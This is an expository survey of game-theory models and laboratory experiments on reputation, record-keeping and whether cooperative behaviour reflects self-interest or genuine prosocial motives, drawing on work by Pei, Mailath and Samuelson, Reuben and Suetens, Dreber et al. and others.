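Suppose buyers remember ten rounds, and a seller with a clean record shirks and later regains a clean record. Just before it does, its only visible lapse is ten rounds old and about to drop out of view. High effort now would give it a clean record, and low effort would give it a record with one fresh lapse. It had the same two prospects when it shirked with a clean record, so its different choice now must come from the current round's payoffs. High effort reduces the seller's current payoff less when buyers trust it more, so they must trust it at least as much with the one old lapse as with a clean record.

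But then a clean record isn't worth working for. Buyers can't see the order of events, so they treat all records with one lapse the same. Pei shows that the seller would do better either by shirking immediately and repeating the cycle without the clean round, or by shirking once every ten rounds so that buyers always see exactly one lapse.

A strategic seller therefore shirks in at most one round while its visible record is clean. A buyer who sees a clean record doesn't know the date, so he thinks he is unlikely to have arrived in that round. If he initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the seller is committed to high effort, and δ is 0.99, he puts the probability of high effort at 91% or more.

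The strategic seller behaves more like the committed one when buyers have shorter memories. Suppose buyers need a 90% chance of high effort before they trust the seller. If they remember ten rounds, there is an equilibrium in which the strategic seller shirks every tenth round. A buyer who sees one lapse knows that the seller is strategic, but he still trusts it because he thinks the chance that it will shirk this time is only about one in ten. If buyers remember nine rounds or fewer, shirking once per remembered stretch would make the risk at least one in nine, and they would refuse. With these shorter memories, a patient strategic seller makes high effort in nearly all rounds in every equilibrium, except the first few and some so distant that it hardly cares about them.

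With these short memories, the two sellers exert high effort almost equally often, and only a complete archive could reveal the strategic seller's few lapses. With longer memories, buyers may be able to tell the sellers apart but have no reason to treat them differently.

The result changes if effort costs the seller the same whether or not buyers trust it. Mailath and Samuelson give an example in which buyers see only the previous round and think it at least 50% likely that the seller is committed. The strategic seller shirks after a round of high effort, and otherwise makes high effort half the time. It makes high effort in only a third of rounds and never twice in a row, so anyone who saw two consecutive rounds would know which seller it was. After a round of high effort, the strategic seller is indifferent between shirking and making high effort again. If effort cost even slightly less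 when buyers trusted the seller, it would stop shirking after those rounds and the cycle would end.

A rating can also protect a reputation by withholding information. In a model that Mailath and Samuelson describe, an agency sees a seller's noisy results and publishes only a current rating. Buyers never get enough data to learn the seller's type, so a patient strategic seller can earn nearly as much as a committed one after any history. The strategic seller works hard except in rare spells of punishment, and someone with access to the agency's files could tell it apart from a committed seller.

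### Players who edit their own records

In the short-memory model, the seller can change what buyers see only by behaving differently. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2025) removes that restriction. Members of a large population meet at random, play one round of the prisoner's dilemma and part. Each round leaves a mark on each player's record, which the next partner sees. In one version players can delete marks, and in another they can add them. Partners can't see a player's age or what the player has changed.

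Suppose players can delete marks from their records. A player can then defect, delete the new mark and begin the next round with the same record, so defecting never worsens its prospects. Partners can therefore reward cooperation but not punish defection, and the rewards eventually run out.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating costs at least 1 in the current round. If the player values the next round at 0.9 of this one, cooperation is worthwhile only if it raises the player's average future payoff by at least 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. That average can't be below 1 or above 5, so it can rise by this much at most 36 times. Pei's proof turns this into a limit on how much cooperation there can be in the whole population:

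| Expected lifespan in rounds | Most rounds of cooperation by one player | Highest possible share of cooperative moves |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33 | 28% |
| 1,000 | 36 | 3.5% |
| 10,000 | 36 | 0.4% |

In the two-partner model, a higher chance of another round made cooperation easier to sustain, but here it lengthens the player's life and so makes the few cooperative rounds a smaller share of it. The result holds for any fixed level of patience, provided lifespans are long enough.

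A player who can add marks to its own record can give itself today any record it will have later. Its prospects therefore never improve, and partners can motivate it only by punishing bad marks. If marks are noisy, even a cooperator collects bad ones by accident, and it eventually has so little left to lose that punishment no longer deters it from defecting. Grim trigger can sustain full cooperation however long players live if marks are always accurate, because cooperators then never receive a bad one.

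Players with intermediate lifespans can sometimes do better. In an equilibrium Pei constructs for players who can delete marks, "juniors" have no good marks and "seniors" have at least one. Seniors always defect. Juniors always cooperate with seniors, and sometimes with each other, because a single good mark makes them seniors.

Suppose marks are accurate, players live for five rounds on average, and they value the next round, if they survive to it, at 0.95 times the current one. With the payoffs above, juniors cooperate with each other about 30% of the time, and about 19% of all moves are cooperative. Once lifespans exceed about 57 rounds, seniors meet too few juniors to exploit, so the benefit of being a senior no longer outweighs the loss from becoming one.

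Each player cooperates only once and then defects for the rest of its life, so I wouldn't call this preserving trust. A player that always cooperated would differ from the others as soon as it had earned its first good mark. If it never deleted anything, partners could recognise it by its long record.

*Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023) models an honest firm that always supplies high quality and never deletes a review. It also models an opportunistic firm that chooses its quality and can delete reviews, which costs less than supplying high quality. Because the opportunistic firm can hide low quality by deleting reviews, the only evidence of honesty is the length of a good record. This gives the opportunistic firm some incentive to supply high quality while it builds that record.

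But building the record takes too long. Suppose 90% of firms are honest, and every opportunistic firm has fewer than ten reviews. If firms last 100 rounds on average, a firm with that few reviews has a 46% chance of being honest. If they last 1,000 rounds, the chance is only 8%, because few honest firms are that young. Customers therefore distrust new firms, including honest ones. Pei proves that when firms live long enough, an opportunistic firm earns little more than it would if nobody ever trusted it, even if such firms are rare.

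Knowing the firm's founding date and number of sales would help buyers a great deal. In this model, an honest firm with 500 past customers should have 500 reviews, so buyers could tell if any had been deleted. The share of good reviews is much less informative. Pei cites evidence that 99.3% of eBay reviews were positive even though many buyers were dissatisfied.

### Sellers who may have changed

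Buyers never finish learning a seller's type if the business can change hands without their noticing.

Mailath and Samuelson describe a seller with an open record whose type may change in this way. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a new owner each round, and 40% of new owners are committed to high effort. After any round of low effort, buyers believe there is a 2% chance that the current owner is committed. Successive rounds of high effort then raise this belief to 6%, 13%, 27% and 53%. Until the belief passes 50%, a strategic owner randomises between high and low effort. Once it passes 50%, buyers are sure to trust the seller, and a strategic owner shirks, which returns the belief to 2%.

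A strategic owner therefore never puts in high effort more than four times in a row. Five high-effort rounds in a row under one owner would prove that the owner was committed, but buyers don't know when the business was last sold, so they can't tell whether one owner was responsible for all five.

A seller can behave well more consistently when buyers fear a bad owner than when they hope for a good one. In another of Mailath and Samuelson's models, buyers see noisy results and worry that the seller is inept and will never make any effort. They pay what they expect the product to be worth, which depends only on their belief about the seller. Suppose results are good 90% of the time after high effort and 20% after low effort. If buyers are 99.9% sure that the seller is competent and ownership never changes, a bad result lowers the price by only about 0.5%, so the seller has little reason to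 keep making an effort.

If there is a 5% chance of a new owner each round and half of new owners are inept, buyers can never be more than about 97% sure that the seller is competent. From that level, a bad result lowers their belief to 78% and the price by about 15%. If high effort costs little enough, there is an equilibrium in which the competent self-interested seller always makes high effort, whatever the results. An observer could not then distinguish it from a seller with a fixed rule of high effort, even with the full record and a list of past owners. The observer could learn more by watching what the seller did if effort became expensive, or if buyers became certain that the owner would never change.

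### A bad reputation that outlives its cause

A change of owner doesn't always give the business a fresh start. In *The Reputation Trap*, Levine (2021) models a seller whose effort everyone sees if people buy from it but may miss if they don't. Buyers know only the latest news about the seller. Some sellers always make an effort, some never do, and the rest are strategic. A seller's type changes only rarely.

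Suppose a strategic seller earns 1 per round when people buy, effort costs 0.7 per round whether they buy or not, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. With a good reputation, the seller makes a profit of 0.3 per round. If it shirked, it would save 0.7 now but lose future profits worth 2.7, so it keeps making an effort.

If the same seller has a bad reputation, perhaps because a previous owner never made any effort, nobody buys, and there is only a 20% chance each round that anyone would notice an improvement. Working until someone noticed would cost an expected 2.5 in present value, for later income worth only about 1.9. The seller therefore makes no effort, and buyers are right to stay away. Levine proves that if types change rarely enough, this is the only equilibrium for effort costs between about 0.64 and 0.9. A strategic seller always makes an effort if the cost is below that range, and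 never does if it is above.

Strategic and committed sellers have identical records as long as both have good reputations. With a bad reputation, the committed seller keeps making an effort and gets noticed after five rounds on average, while the strategic one gives up. To tell them apart, an observer would have to see how they behave when they have no customers. A seller with a conscience might also give up if its inner penalty applies only to betraying people who trust it, because it would then have the same reason to give up as a purely self-interested seller.

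The trap disappears if the seller can see that a buyer has come in before it decides how hard to work. A strategic seller would then make an effort for that buyer, and buyers would come in if they knew this.

### Records that leave out what the agent knew

Even a complete record of actions can fail to show whether an agent is honest. Suppose an honest adviser recommends a product only if it is good, while a careless one tosses a coin. If half of all products are good, both recommend buying half the time. Clients who see every past recommendation but never learn which products were good could not tell the two advisers apart, however long the record.

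Clients can buy only what the adviser recommends. They gain 1 from a good product and lose 2 on a bad one, so they should follow a recommendation only if there is at least a one-in-three chance that the adviser is honest rather than careless.

*Marginal Reputation* (Luo and Wolitzky, 2025) shows when an agent can build a reputation for honesty even though observers see only its actions. This depends on how a self-interested agent would act. Suppose a self-interested adviser recommends products, half of which are good. It earns 1 whenever a client buys, but loses 0.1, perhaps through complaints, whenever it recommends a bad product. If it tossed a coin, it would recommend some bad products and pass over equally many good ones. By recommending those good products instead of the bad ones, it could avoid the 0.1 losses and still recommend buying just as often. A self-interested adviser that recommends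 half of all products would therefore pick the good ones.

Honest advice is what Luo and Wolitzky call a "confound-defeating" strategy. The agent does strictly better with such a strategy than with any other that produces the same frequency of actions, however observers respond, as long as their response makes sense given some strategy consistent with the record. If clients think the adviser might be committed to honesty, a patient self-interested adviser can then count on earning nearly as much as a known honest adviser would, which is 0.5 a round here. But it might still do at least as well by sometimes giving dishonest advice.

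If the makers of bad products paid the adviser 0.2 for each recommendation, the same swap would favour bad products. Clients would then have good reason to distrust any adviser they thought likely to be self-interested, even if that adviser was honest.

Luo and Wolitzky give a similar example in which customers know how often a chef cooks carefully but not how good the fish was. The customers want good fish, carefully cooked. If taking care is harder for the chef when the fish is bad, a patient chef can secure an average payoff of 1.5 by taking care only with good fish. If it is easier when the fish is bad, his payoff is close to zero when customers think committed chefs are rare.

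Incentives can't rule out an adviser who tosses coins out of habit. Such an adviser would leave the same record as an honest one, so the record can't change how likely clients think one is relative to the other. Suppose clients initially think honest advisers are twice as common as habitual coin-tossers. If the record convinced them that the adviser wasn't self-interested, they would think it two-thirds likely to be honest, which is enough for them to follow its advice. If they thought coin-tossers were nine times as common as honest advisers, the chance would be only 10%, and an honest adviser could fail to win their trust. Luo and Wolitzky's result therefore also requires that clients think honest advisers sufficiently likely compared with others who would leave the same record.

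Checking a few products would show whether the adviser is honest much faster than collecting more recommendations would. Each match between a product's quality and the advice doubles the odds that the adviser is honest rather than tossing a coin, so five matches multiply those odds by 32. A single mismatch shows that the adviser isn't perfectly honest.

Buyers may also doubt how much a good record proves. *The fragility of reputation effects* (Vong, 2026) examines buyers who are unsure how the signals they see relate to the seller's conduct. If they mistakenly doubt, even very slightly, that commitment explains the signals, the seller can lose the whole benefit of reputation. The seller with noisy results discussed earlier could then earn no more than 1.86 on average, which is its maximum when buyers know it is strategic. Without that doubt, a small chance of commitment guaranteed it 1.97.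 Independent evidence of how often high effort leads to a good result would address the doubt directly.

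## Experiments that remove the future or the audience

Players who cooperate in a round they know is the last must care about something besides future earnings, unless they have misunderstood the game. Those who defect in that round may be self-interested, or they may be conditional cooperators who expect their partner to defect. To identify the motive, an experimenter has to remove future rounds and tell the player what the partner will do.

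### Asking in advance about the last round

Reuben and Suetens ran an experiment of this kind in 2007 with 180 people at Tilburg University. Pairs played a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved first, and after each round the game continued with probability 0.6. Mutual cooperation paid each player 22 and mutual defection 15, while a player who defected against a cooperating partner got 33 and left the partner with 10.

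In the main version, 30 pairs made their choices before learning whether the round was the last. The first mover stated one choice in case the game continued and another in case it ended. The second mover stated four, one for each combination of whether the game continued and whether the first mover cooperated. The computer then announced whether the game was over and carried out the choices that applied. Players saw what their partner had done, but not what the partner would have done otherwise.

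The most informative answer is the second mover's response to cooperation by the first mover in the last round. No rounds follow, and he already knows his partner's move. A conditional cooperator therefore cooperates and a self-interested player defects, however pessimistic either was about the partner. Few people reach this situation in ordinary play, because most first movers defect in the last round. Reuben and Suetens got an answer from every second mover by asking in advance.

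| Second mover's plan | While the game continues | In the last round | Share of plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defects | Defects | 44% |
| Reputation building | Copies the first mover | Defects | 33% |
| Strong reciprocity | Copies the first mover | Copies the first mover | 6% |
| Always cooperate | Cooperates | Cooperates | 5% |
| Other plans | | | 13% |

Reputation building accounted for 57% of the second movers' cooperative choices. While the game continued, 48% of all plans returned a first mover's cooperation. In the last round 21% did, including some of the "other" plans. Only about 29% of the plans that returned cooperation while the game continued also did so in the last round, so an observer who saw a second mover repay cooperation in the middle of a game would usually have been wrong to expect the same at the end.

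These percentages come from 30 people. The 6% who followed strong reciprocity are about two people, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 22%. The interval for reputation building is about 17% to 53%. It is fairly safe to conclude that reputation building is more common than strong reciprocity, but the exact shares are uncertain.

The games were also short, averaging 2.73 rounds, and each person played only one. Reuben and Suetens think practice would have taught more people to cooperate strategically, so their figure may be a lower bound. Games this short can't test Milchtaich and Weiss's supposition that long cooperation makes betrayal feel worse.

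With these payoffs, the threshold for δ is (33 − 22)/(33 − 15), or about 0.611. Reuben and Suetens set δ just below it, at 0.6, so that two players who were certain of each other's self-interest would not cooperate, as in a game of known length. But they calculated that a self-interested second mover still does better by building a reputation if more than 2.8% of first movers would keep cooperating with a cooperative partner even in the last round. Against the first movers in the experiment, building a reputation would have earned 48.0 points on average and always defecting 48.1. So the people who always defected were no better at calculating than those who built a reputation, and both groups could have been entirely self-interested. With a higher δ, more of the self-interested players would probably have cooperated until the end, although their answers about the last round need not have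 changed.

Stating choices in advance might make people behave differently from how they would in a real last round. To check this, Reuben and Suetens had 30 more pairs play with advance notice of whether each round was the last, and another 30 play normally, with the second mover seeing the first mover's choice before responding. They found no significant differences. The check is weakest for the last round, which matters most, because only eight second movers in normal play met a cooperating first mover in that round.

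The method doesn't reveal the first movers' motives, because they still had to guess what the second movers would do. About 42% of their plans were to cooperate while the game continued and defect in the last round. Either a self-interested player or a conditional cooperator who expected betrayal could have made this plan. In the last round, the overall cooperation rate fell by about 33 percentage points. Reuben and Suetens attribute 19 of these points to first movers who expected second movers to defect, and 14 to second movers who had been cooperating for strategic reasons. The motives behind more than half of the fall are therefore unclear.

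If a second mover says he would cooperate in the last round, and he has understood the question, he is not purely self-interested at these stakes. If he says he would defect, he may still have a conscience, but his inner penalty for betrayal is smaller than the 11 points he gains. Either answer may change. Among people who played more than one round, 89% of those who planned to defect in the last round kept to their answer in the next round, as did 75% of those willing to cooperate.

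### Reputation building that cannot pay

In *Instrumental Reciprocity as an Error*, Reuben and Suetens (2018) tested whether people who cooperate until the last round and then defect are calculating their profits. They used a game in which that plan always earns less than constant defection.

The game lasted one round, with a 50% chance of a second and final one. A player earned 50 points for betraying a cooperator, 25 for mutual defection and 9 for being betrayed. For mutual cooperation, each player earned 37 points in one version and 30 in the other. In the 37-point version, a second mover who returns cooperation in the first round gives up 13 points. He can then gain at most 25 points in the second round, by betraying a first mover who cooperates again. Because the second round happens only half the time, that gain is worth at most 12.5 points on average. Cooperating in the first round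 therefore loses him at least half a point on average, whatever he believes about the first mover. In the 30-point version, it loses him at least 7.5.

The experiment involved 142 students at Northwestern University. Half were second movers, who again stated their choices for each case. The students played the game once and then 15 more times with randomly chosen partners. The table gives the second movers' plans in the last five games.

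| Second mover's plan | Mutual cooperation pays 37 | Mutual cooperation pays 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 59% | 74% |
| Reciprocate, then defect | 19% | 6% |
| Always reciprocate | 14% | 14% |
| Always cooperate | 1% | 1% |
| Other plans | 7% | 5% |

Many people thus reciprocated only while another round was possible, even though this could not raise their earnings. Practice did not make this less common. The mistake reduced earnings only slightly, since experienced first movers cooperated only 5 to 9% of the time, so the second mover's answer to cooperation seldom took effect. But random errors don't explain the pattern well either, because people defected in the first round and reciprocated in the second only 3% of the time, although that would have earned more.

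Reuben and Suetens offer two explanations. People may have a habit of building a reputation whenever they might meet someone again, which usually serves them well outside the laboratory. Or they may have a weak concern for the other player, which doesn't stop them from betraying him in the last round but does affect their earlier choices. Reuben and Suetens work out the second explanation for people who dislike earning more than their partner, and an inner penalty for betrayal has the same effect.

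Suppose a second mover is sure that the first mover will cooperate now, and will cooperate again only if he reciprocates. In the 37-point version, betraying at once is worth 62.5 points to him and reciprocating first is worth 62. If each betrayal also carries a penalty, he is sure to incur it by betraying at once, but if he waits, he incurs it only if there is a second round. He therefore reciprocates first and betrays later if the penalty is between 1 and 13 points, and never betrays if it is above 13. In the 30-point version, he reciprocates first and betrays later only if the penalty is between 15 and 20 points.

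The narrower range could explain why this plan was less common in the 30-point version. But by the same reasoning, the share of people who always reciprocate should also be lower in that version, because they would need a penalty above 20 instead of 13, and it was 14% in both. Habit explains why people reciprocate at all, but not why they do so less when the reward for cooperation is smaller.

A person who cooperates until the last round and then betrays their partner may be self-interested, have a weak conscience or be following a habit. Willingness to cooperate in the last round was more stable. In both versions, 19% of experienced second movers' plans included returning a first mover's cooperation in the final round, close to the 21% in the earlier experiment, even though this meant giving up 20 points in one version and 13 in the other.

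### Doing favours for a partner who may return them

The prisoner's dilemma has only one size of betrayal and one size of favour. Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2011), in *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity*, varied both to see what people responded to when they did someone a favour.

In their "veto game", a computer draws a payoff between −100 and 100 for each of two players in every round. The two payoffs add up to between 0 and 100. Both players see both payoffs and decide whether to approve them. If both approve, they get those payoffs, and if either vetoes, both get nothing. A player who approves a loss is therefore doing the partner a favour, because the partner gains at least as much as the player loses.

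A player might do such favours for three reasons, and each predicts different choices. An altruist considers how much the partner gains. If he values the partner's points half as much as his own, he will accept a loss of 20 when the partner gains 90 but not when the partner gains 30. A player who wants to repay kindness considers what the partner has done for him. Cabral and colleagues measured the partner's kindness with an index that rises when the partner accepts a large loss and falls when he refuses a small one.

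A self-interested player who hopes for favours in return should approve any loss smaller than the value of continued cooperation and veto any larger one, however much the partner would gain. If both players accept losses of up to 27, exchanging favours earns each about 6.8 points a round more than refusing every loss. With a 0.8 chance of each further round, these future gains are worth about 27, so 27 is the largest loss that self-interest can support if players punish a vetoed favour by ending favours. A harsher punishment, in which players also veto offers that benefit both, could support losses of up to 88.

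The 132 participants, undergraduates at New York University, each played ten of these repeated games. To avoid very short games, Cabral and colleagues guaranteed the first six rounds but made each worth 0.8 times the one before. After that, payoffs stayed constant and the game continued with probability 0.8. Each person made nearly a hundred decisions, enough to estimate what influenced each person's choices separately.

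The choices of 98 people depended only on their own gain or loss. Another 26 also took the partner's gain into account, and eight fitted no category. The partner's past kindness had a significant effect in only five of the 121 cases where Cabral and colleagues could test for it. A simple rule of approving above a cutoff and vetoing below it matched about 94% of decisions. The average cutoff was a loss of about 19 among people who kept the same partner for all ten games, and a loss of between 10 and 13 among those who changed partners.

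Cabral and colleagues describe the 98 as strictly selfish, but the cutoff alone does not establish this. Someone who does any favour that costs less than 20, regardless of whether there will be future interactions, would have the same record. The classification therefore can't separate a self-interested agent from one who follows this fixed rule, because the two behave differently only when there are no future interactions.

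Cabral and colleagues therefore told some participants when a game had reached its last round. Among those who would then get a new partner, approval of losses fell from 19% in earlier rounds to 11% in the last. Among those who weren't told, it stayed at about 15 to 16%. It also hardly changed among those who were told but would keep the same partner for the next game, at 23% before the last round and 24% in it.

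The fall from 19% to 11% shows that many favours were investments. But the future doesn't explain more than half of the original willingness, although the losses on offer were not identical and some approvals may have been mistakes. The 28 people in that group also faced only 98 losses in known last rounds, or three or four each, so the experiment measures a participant's usual cutoff much better than whether he would keep it when it could no longer affect later rounds.

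Past kindness did seem to matter over a longer period. Among people who kept the same partner and were not told about last rounds, those whose partners had been kinder in the first five games tended to accept larger losses in the last five, though the correlation was weak (about 0.29 in size). The published version, *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity* (2014), likewise concludes that behaviour was broadly consistent with self-interested investment, but that past kindness had a subtler influence. A self-interested player also has reason to do more for a generous partner, who is more likely to return the favour, so gratitude and investment are hard to separate even in a long record.

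### An unexpected second meeting

An experimenter can also remove the future by not telling participants about it. Johnsen and Kvaløy (2014), in *Does Instrumental Reciprocity Crowd out Prosocial Behavior?*, had 196 people in Stavanger play a trust game. A sender and a responder each received 100 units. The sender could pass any amount to the responder, the experimenter tripled it, and the responder decided how much to return. Each sender played once with each of four responders, then played with the same four again after a reminder of what had happened the first time.

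One group knew from the start that they would meet twice. The other group knew that the experiment had a second part but not that it was another meeting. Both groups knew that the second meeting was the last.

| | First meeting, announced | Second meeting, announced | First meeting, surprise | Second meeting, surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who sent something | 98% | 77% | 88% | 70% |
| Trusted responders who returned more than the sender had sent | 73% | 34% | 53% | 62% |
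| Average profit or loss on money sent | +48% | −22% | +5% | +28% |

Responders were more honest in the first meeting when they expected a second, as reputation theory predicts. But more than half were honest even when they had no reason to expect another. If the two groups contained similar people, most of the first-meeting honesty in the group that expected a second would have occurred without that expectation.

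Neither senders nor researchers could tell from one honest repayment whether a responder was looking ahead, but this mattered when the pair met again. Among pairs in which the sender trusted and the responder honoured that trust, about 75% did the same again if the second meeting was a surprise, but only about 36% did if both had expected it.

Senders seem to have only partly understood the difference. Johnsen and Kvaløy estimate that each extra unit a responder returned in the first meeting raised the amount the sender risked in the second by 0.49 units when the second meeting was a surprise and by 0.37 when it had been announced. Senders thus gave kindness that might have been strategic about three quarters of the weight they gave to kindness that probably wasn't. This was too much weight on average, since those who trusted in an announced second meeting lost 22% of what they sent.

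The 34% is surprisingly low. If responders were of two fixed types, and the 53% who were honest in a one-off meeting were always honest, at least about half of the trusted responders should have been honest in the announced second meeting too. In Johnsen and Kvaløy's version of this model, announcing the second meeting can never reduce the share of pairs who cooperate both times. In the experiment, that share was 26% with the announcement and 35% without it. This difference is only just statistically significant, and each person belonged to four of the pairs, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the larger differences in the table.

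In *Does strategic kindness crowd out prosocial behavior?* (2016), Johnsen and Kvaløy suggest that strategic motives crowd out genuine ones. In the announced game, senders could not pick out and reward genuine kindness, and responders could not prove that theirs was genuine. Johnsen and Kvaløy say they can't tell which of these problems was responsible.

If they are right, people may look more self-interested in a known last round than they would in a single encounter with a stranger. Someone who betrays an old partner at the announced end of a relationship might have treated him honestly had they met only once. Milchtaich and Weiss assume the opposite, that shared history makes betrayal harder. The experiment's two meetings are too few to show which effect would be stronger after years of cooperation.

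The test also depends on participants not expecting to meet the same people again. They knew that a second part was coming, and some may have suspected that it would involve the same people. An honest responder who suspected nothing gave good evidence that he cared about something besides future profit, at least when the amount he could keep was about $7. An observer could not repeat the test on him many times, because after one surprise he would have reason to expect another. Comparing the two groups shows how much an expected future changes behaviour on average, but not which honest responders in the announced group would have been dishonest without it.

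### Removing the audience

Even in a continuing relationship, a self-interested agent may have no reason to behave well if nobody finds out what it does. Burton-Chellew et al. (2017), in *Evidence for strategic cooperation in humans*, varied what other people would learn. They used a public goods game, in which members of a group choose how much to contribute to a shared fund. Contributions benefit the whole group but cost the contributor more than he gets back.

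A self-interested member may contribute in the hope that the others will contribute later, but this can only work if they see his contribution. Experiments of this kind usually let people see what their groupmates do and how much they themselves earn, so a change in contributions could reflect what they have learned. Burton-Chellew et al. withheld both kinds of information during the game. Telling some participants that their groupmates would be informed of their behaviour raised their initial cooperation from 17% to 50%.

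The increase can't have been a response to others' behavior or to experience, so it must have come from what participants expected to follow from being seen. They may have expected an effect on later contributions, but they may also have expected shame or approval, which matter to some people even when nobody can reciprocate. An agent whose conscience is more active when others are watching would react to visibility just as a self-interested agent does. Informing groupmates only after the last round would help separate these motives, since the information could no longer affect anyone's contributions.

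An audience doesn't usually make such a large difference. *Does observability affect prosociality?*, a meta-analysis, finds that being observed makes people slightly more prosocial on average, though the effect varies considerably with the circumstances. Some of the experiments only made people feel observed, for example by having them complete sentences about being in public. A self-interested person has little to gain from such an audience, so the small average effect doesn't contradict the larger one in a group whose members can respond.

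The meaning of the remaining 17% is also unclear. It might come from people who, like a fixed-rule agent, contribute whether or not anyone knows. But Burton-Chellew et al. found that many participants played as if they did not understand the game, and that these people made strategic cooperation harder to detect. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* reports another set of experiments, in which most participants misunderstood the payoffs, as their play with computerised groupmates showed. Contributions fell most when people could see their own earnings, whether or not they also saw what others contributed. More than half of the participants said they wanted to make as much money as possible.

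A confused player can therefore look like an honest one, as in Duffy and colleagues' experiment with a computer partner. A person's anonymous contribution is evidence of concern for the group only if he also keeps his money when his groupmates are computers. Even then, the experiment has removed only the audience that could reward him. He knows the researchers are recording his choices, and he may care what they think.

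## Experiments that measure generosity separately

If self-interested and trust-preserving people act alike in a long relationship, a person's generosity should not predict whether they cooperate in it. Generosity should predict cooperation when the relationship is too short, or the gains from cooperating are too small, for self-interested people to cooperate. Researchers can test this by measuring each person's generosity in a separate one-off task and comparing it with their behaviour in a repeated game.

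### Giving to a stranger and cooperating with a partner

*Who Cooperates in Repeated Games* (Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand, 2014) studied 278 people, mostly students in the Boston area. Each played about eleven repeated prisoner's dilemmas with different partners, and after each round the game continued with probability 7/8. Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 units, depending on the session, for benefit-to-cost ratios of 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4. The computer reversed each move with probability 1/8, and the partner couldn't tell whether a defection was deliberate.

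Afterwards, each participant received $6 and could give any part of it to a stranger in a later experiment, who would get no other payment. Economists call this a dictator game because the recipient has no say. About 45% of participants gave something, and the average gift was $1.07.

Without the reversals, cooperation at a ratio of 1.5 would require a δ of at least 2/3, well below the actual 7/8. But the reversals weaken the link between what a player does now and what the partner does next. If the partner plays tit-for-tat, a cooperative move that costs 2 raises the chance of receiving 3 in the next round by only 3/4, from 1/8 to 7/8. With δ at 7/8, the move's expected return is 7/8 × 3/4 × 3, or about 1.97, slightly less than its cost. Dreber and colleagues report that always defecting is the only equilibrium at this ratio, while the higher ratios also allow equilibria in which players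 start by cooperating.

The table compares people who gave something in the dictator game with people who gave nothing, using the last four repeated games of each session. It covers 240 people because the earliest sessions had no dictator game.

| | Ratio 1.5 | Ratios 2, 2.5 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 72 | 168 |
| Estimated cooperation by people who gave nothing | 24% | 55% |
| Extra cooperation by people who gave something | 16 points | 4 points |
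| 95% confidence interval for the extra cooperation | 1 to 31 points | −6 to 14 points |

Equivalence predicts this pattern. Generous people cooperated more at a ratio of 1.5, where a player who understands the game needs some motive besides money to cooperate. Generosity made little difference at higher ratios, where a self-interested player may also have good reason to cooperate.

The confidence intervals for the two cases overlap a great deal, which weakens the evidence for a contrast between them. The difference between the two effects is statistically significant only when Dreber and colleagues adjust for characteristics such as gender, age and field of study. Without that adjustment, giving also did not significantly predict cooperation at any ratio in the first round of a game, before the partner's behaviour could have an influence.

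People's strategies fit the pattern somewhat better. At a ratio of 1.5, players who gave nothing were more likely than givers to always defect. At the higher ratios they were, if anything, slightly less likely to do so. At a ratio of 4, always defecting earned about 21 units per game, compared with nearly 30 for the best strategies, yet an estimated 23% of players used it. Dreber and colleagues suggest that the reversals made it hard for these players to learn that cooperation would pay.

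Some people may also have cooperated at 1.5 because they wrongly thought it would earn them more. Always defecting earned 3.7 units per game there, and tit-for-tat only 2.4. But in a questionnaire, people who cooperated more gave more weight to earning the most points in the long run as a reason for cooperating.

Dreber and colleagues also asked whether concern for the partner could explain the strategies people chose. Behaviour at a ratio of 1.5 fits fairly well with the assumption that players value the partner's money at 22% of their own. At a ratio of 4, however, such players should cooperate almost unconditionally, and few people did.

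### Putting similar people together

Kölle, Quercia and Tripodi (2025), in *Social preferences under the shadow of the future*, changed whom people played with. They ran five experiments with 1,074 students in Cologne and Bonn. Mutual cooperation paid each player €15 and mutual defection €10, while a player who betrayed a cooperator got €25 and left the partner with nothing. With these payoffs, the threshold for δ is 0.67. They chose the amounts to match the incentives in Dreber and colleagues' 1.5 games, but did not reverse any moves.

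Participants first said what they would do in a one-off game if the other player had cooperated. Reuben and Suetens asked the same question about the last round of a repeated game. Cooperating meant giving up €10, and 44% said they would do it. Kölle and colleagues classified these participants as prosocial and the other 56% as selfish. Nearly all the prosocial participants would have defected against a defector, so they were either conditional cooperators or people with an inner penalty of more than €10 for betrayal. Only 4% of all participants would have cooperated whatever the other player did.

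Kölle and colleagues then formed groups, usually of ten, that were entirely prosocial, entirely selfish or mixed. Members played 20 repeated games (40 in one experiment), each with a randomly chosen partner from their own group. The table shows how often members cooperated in the first round, averaged over 20 games.

| | Prosocial groups | Mixed groups | Selfish groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.6, members told what kind of group they were in | 72% | 35% | 18% |
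| δ = 0.6, members not told | 68% | 46% | 22% |
| δ = 0.8, members told | 85% | 67% | 40% |

When δ is 0.6, self-interested players can't sustain cooperation, but prosocial players who expect each other to cooperate can. The large difference between these groups therefore agrees with the theory and with what Dreber and colleagues found at a ratio of 1.5.

Prosocial people still needed confidence in their partners. Suppose a player feels a penalty for betraying his partner that exactly cancels the €10 gain. With δ at 0.6, he does better by playing tit-for-tat than by always defecting only if he thinks there is at least a 57% chance that his partner will play tit-for-tat too. About half the members of mixed groups were prosocial, so even if all of them had cooperated, the chance of meeting a cooperator would have been too low. First-round cooperation fell from 47% in the first game to 29% over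 the last ten in mixed groups, and from 81% to 66% in prosocial groups. In the experiment with 40 games, prosocial groups cooperated 61% of the time in the second half, compared with 22% for selfish groups.

Telling people what kind of group they were in made surprisingly little difference to these averages. Members of a prosocial group who weren't told this could still learn from experience that their partners tended to cooperate. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the version in which people were told took place in Cologne and the other in Bonn.

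The unannounced version also allows a comparison of individuals. In the first round of the first game, participants knew nothing about their group and had not yet played with anyone in it, so the group could not have affected their choices. In that round, 64% of people in prosocial groups cooperated, compared with 26% in selfish groups (Kölle, Quercia and Tripodi 2023, *Social Preferences under the Shadow of the Future*, an earlier version of the paper). At δ = 0.6, a person's answer about a one-off game thus predicted their first move with a stranger well. Some of the difference may still come from expectations, if people who are willing to cooperate also tend to think that strangers are.

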